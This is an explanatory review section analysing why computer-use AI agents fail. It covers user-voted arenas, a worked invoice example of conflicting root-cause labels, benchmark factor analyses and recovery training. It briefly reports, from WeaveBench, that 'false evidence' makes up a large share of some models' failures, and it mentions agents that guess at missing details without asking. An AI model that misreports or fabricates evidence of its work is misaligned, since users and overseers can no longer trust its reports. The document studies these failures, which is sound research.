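Researchers chose the tasks in all these studies, though some tasks, as in *WeaveBench*, began as real users' requests. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead let people bring their own. Each user set up a computer, typed a request and watched recordings of two anonymous agents attempting it. The user then chose the better agent and marked whether each had done the task correctly. The study collected 2,201 usable votes on 12 agents from 2024 and 2025.

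CoAct-1, which can write code and call tools as well as use the screen, outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld's scripted tests but did worse with real users. It scored 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% to 48% without tools in the OSWorld comparisons described earlier. Users marked 41.8% of CoAct-1's attempts as correct, compared with 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 working through the screen.

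Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute failures by the agent CoAct-1 to poor tool choice. It often wrote code for tasks that were easier to do on the screen, and when the code failed, nothing on the screen showed the failure. It did well on technical tasks such as debugging.

That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate it from other possible causes. CoAct-1 was the only agent of its kind and took part in 110 votes, so its true rate could be from about 33% to 51%. Users' requests were also vaguer than OSWorld's, which could lower any agent's score. And because users judged recordings of the screen, they may have missed correct work that the agent did in code. Running CoAct-1 on the same requests with its tools switched off would show how much the tools contributed to its low score.

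Three people relabelled 100 of the runs and agreed fairly well on which were correct (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The study reports no agreement figure for the causes of failure. Besides missed clicks and poor plans, it describes agents that lost track of long tasks, guessed at missing details instead of asking, or got small actions wrong, such as adding text to a field when they should have replaced it. It doesn't report how often each happened.

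### One run with three labels

Even careful readers can disagree because a run often contains several errors. Suppose the invoice agent does the following:

| Step | What the agent does | Figure for travel |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Converts the travel invoice with "$" as the currency and writes down the result | 450 |
| 40 | Notices the Australian address and converts again with "AUD" | 300 |
| 55 | Copies the old figure from its notes into the spreadsheet | 450 |
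| 90 | Sends the spreadsheet without opening the spending rule | 450 |

The correct entry is 200. Which error caused the failure depends on the reader's rule:

- **The first error** is the bad argument at step 12, a failure of tool use.
- **The first error that the agent never corrected** is at step 55, where it failed to carry the new result into the spreadsheet. This looks like a composition failure, though a reader who hadn't tested the parts separately could equally call it forgetting.
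- **The error that made the failure final** is sending the file at step 90, a failure of planning.

The rules in these studies differ in this way. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to work backwards to the earliest step that introduced a new causal error. That rule could lead to step 12, because the 450 in the spreadsheet came from the bad conversion. Hu, Li and colleagues look for the earliest action that the agent doesn't undo and that made an otherwise solvable task fail, which points to step 55. Dong and colleagues choose the earliest failure that makes the run unsuccessful, so they would probably also pick step 55. Under their categories, though, it would be an execution error because the agent lost track of earlier information.

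Correcting any one error alone would not have saved this run. With a correct first conversion, the agent would have entered 300 and sent it. If it had copied the newer figure at step 55, it would also have sent 300. If it had read the rule before sending and taken two thirds of the figure in the spreadsheet, it would have sent 300 instead of 450. To reach the correct figure of 200, it had to apply the rule and avoid at least one of the two earlier errors.

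Something similar happens in real runs. Zhang and colleagues restarted 144 failed Claude runs one step before the main error and gave the agent a person's diagnosis and correction. The agent avoided the original error in 75 runs but completed only 46 tasks. So in at least 29 runs, correcting the labelled cause was not enough to complete the task. The diagnoses did help, since the agent completed 20 tasks when restarted without one.

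The cause can also occur long before the visible failure. In *CUA-Recovery*, errors became apparent a median of 17 steps after they happened, and 60% of those that became apparent did so only at the last step. Before using the runs in experiments, the team repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each run had only one root cause. This makes the experiments cleaner but removes runs in which several errors combine.

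AI judges find it difficult to locate the decisive step in a failed run. *ReCast* (2026) used three AI judges to identify that step in 1,496 failed runs by general language-model agents, not specifically computer-use agents. All three judges agreed in 51% of runs. In 26%, there was no majority, and the choice went to manual review.

### Why the shares differ

The causes found depend heavily on the choice of tasks. ComponentBench's short tasks mainly test how agents handle controls, while the long workflows of *CUA-Recovery* give them many more chances to make bad decisions.

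*EgoUseBench* (2026) shows that the causes of failure can differ between settings within one benchmark. Its agents work on websites, and in some settings a first-person video supplies part of the request. A model labelled the causes of 604 failed runs, and a person decided the unclear cases. In the ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of failures came from not matching the user's description to the right item on the site. In the online setting with video, this was still the main cause for Kimi and a Qwen model, at 50.0% of their failures. For Terra and DeepSeek, the main cause was settling on an item too soon or sticking with it after the request changed (45.7%).

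The mix of errors also depends on where they come from. Hu, Li and colleagues estimate that execution errors make up 84.3% of errors in AgentNet, a set of human demonstrations, and 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, where researchers inserted the mistakes, but only 19.1% of agents' own failures. Inserted errors such as invalid clicks are easy to produce and spot, so training an agent to recover from them might not prepare it for most of the errors it makes itself.

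The two studies also categorise failures differently. Zhang and colleagues count losing track of a fact as a reasoning failure, while Dong and colleagues count it as an execution failure. Misjudging progress is also a reasoning failure in the first study, but in the second it would usually fall under checking and feedback. Some of the difference between 53.9% for reasoning and 35.2% for planning therefore comes from these definitions.

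No study in the table has a category for composition failures. A transcript alone can't establish that an error is a composition failure, so people reading transcripts will tend to classify such errors as planning, memory or execution failures. These studies therefore can't show how common composition failures are.

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks, runs into the same difficulty. It groups more than 60 named types of error into six clusters: tool calls, planning under constraints, decline over long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement. Composition appears as a pattern across several of these clusters rather than as its own cluster, with agents that do well on the parts of a task still failing the whole.

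The synthesis separates tool use, planning and long tasks, and it supports its clusters by citing the similarity between independent lists of errors. However, it is a narrative review rather than a systematic one, and such lists are not always independent. For example, Dong and colleagues adapted theirs from MAST, a list of multi-agent failures that the synthesis also covers.

Treating a label as a hypothesis and testing it is more reliable. For *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, one researcher read 200 randomly chosen runs and a second reviewed the labels. The team then tested each suspected cause by changing one feature of the task. For instance, to test whether agents drifted from the user's goals, it reversed the order of preferences that were meant to count equally. If the order changes what the agent buys, the drift is real, regardless of how often readers labelled it.

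### Three abilities or one?

If a single ability governed tool use, composition and planning, a better model would improve at all three together, and sorting the failures would be less useful. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers some evidence of such an ability. It uses principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum accounts for about half the variation, and all its weights are positive, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

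Part of that correlation reflects when the models were released. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The analysis also showed signs of a weaker second factor, though it is only borderline significant. Models that score high on this factor tend to do relatively better on agent benchmarks, including OSWorld, than on video understanding and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models score highest on it and GPT-5 lowest.

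Benchmark scores can't show whether there is one ability or several. If a developer halved both click errors and planning errors with every release, the two skills would be perfectly correlated across models, but practice at clicking might still not improve planning. Epoch AI likewise argues that scores would look much alike whether one deep ability drove everything or developers worked on many separate abilities at once. OSWorld scores also mix all three failures, so a factor analysis of whole benchmarks can't separate them.

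Models with similar overall scores are a better test, because their general ability is about equal.

| Model | Tasks completed | Clicks | Drags and moves | Keyboard | Steps on an impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 88.0% | 44.9% | 93.0% | 39.8 |
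| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 17.8 |

*Results from Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The three middle columns give the share of actions that advanced a feasible subgoal.*

The five models are within 3 points of each other on task completion but differ widely in dragging, typing and giving up on impossible tasks. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, success at dragging rose by 33 points, but task completion rose by only 1 point. A large improvement in one skill can evidently leave task completion almost unchanged, perhaps because few tasks depend on that skill or because agents can complete them without it.

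*WeaveBench* reports a similar case. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed nearly the same share of tasks (33.3% and 35.1%), but false evidence made up 46% of GPT-5.5's failures and about 30% of Opus 4.7's. This difference may depend on the harness as well as the model. Opus 4.7 passed more tasks than GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code (41.2% against 14.9%) but fewer in OpenAI's Codex (13.2% against 35.1%), so no single ranking by ability fits both harnesses.

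These differences are good evidence against a single ability, but they don't correspond neatly to tool use, composition and planning. They concern narrower skills, such as dragging, or habits, such as knowing when to stop.

Remedies could provide more direct evidence about causes if each fixed only one kind of failure. Hu, Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on runs in which an agent makes an error, continues for a while and then repairs it. The share of errors the model detected in its own failed runs rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on a similar amount of successful work from the same workflows raised it only to 23.6%, so the benefit came from the recovery examples and not just from additional training.

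The trained model could also recover from errors that had caused a stronger model, Kimi K3, to fail. When it took over Kimi K3's failed runs immediately after the error, it completed 16.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 11.6% for Kimi K3. On ordinary tasks from a clean start, it completed only 24.5%, compared with 66.9% for Kimi K3. The recovery comparison is somewhat unfair to Kimi K3, because it had already failed those runs, but it suggests that recovering from errors is partly separate from general ability.

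But this remedy also raised the small model's success rate on tasks begun from a clean start, from 9.2% to 24.5%. Better recovery could explain this gain if many ordinary tasks involve recovering from a mistake, so the result doesn't show that recovery and the other skills are the same.

Earlier remedies also did not target a single failure. AGENT-NEXUS improved success on composite tasks by supplying both a plan and a memory, and most of ToolCUA's gain came from better use of the screen rather than better choices between screen and tool. The supplied-plan experiments separate two of the failures more clearly, because models that had the whole plan still made more errors as the run went on.

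Nobody has yet tried all three kinds of remedy on the same agents. A tester could measure several models released within a few months of each other on single tool calls, short tasks that combine skills they already have, and tasks that need a plan. The tester could then add clearer tool descriptions, practice at passing results between programs, and a supplied plan, one at a time. If the three failures are distinct, each remedy should mainly improve the score on the matching test. If all three remedies raised all three scores by similar amounts, the distinction would be of little use for fixing agents, even if it still described what went wrong.
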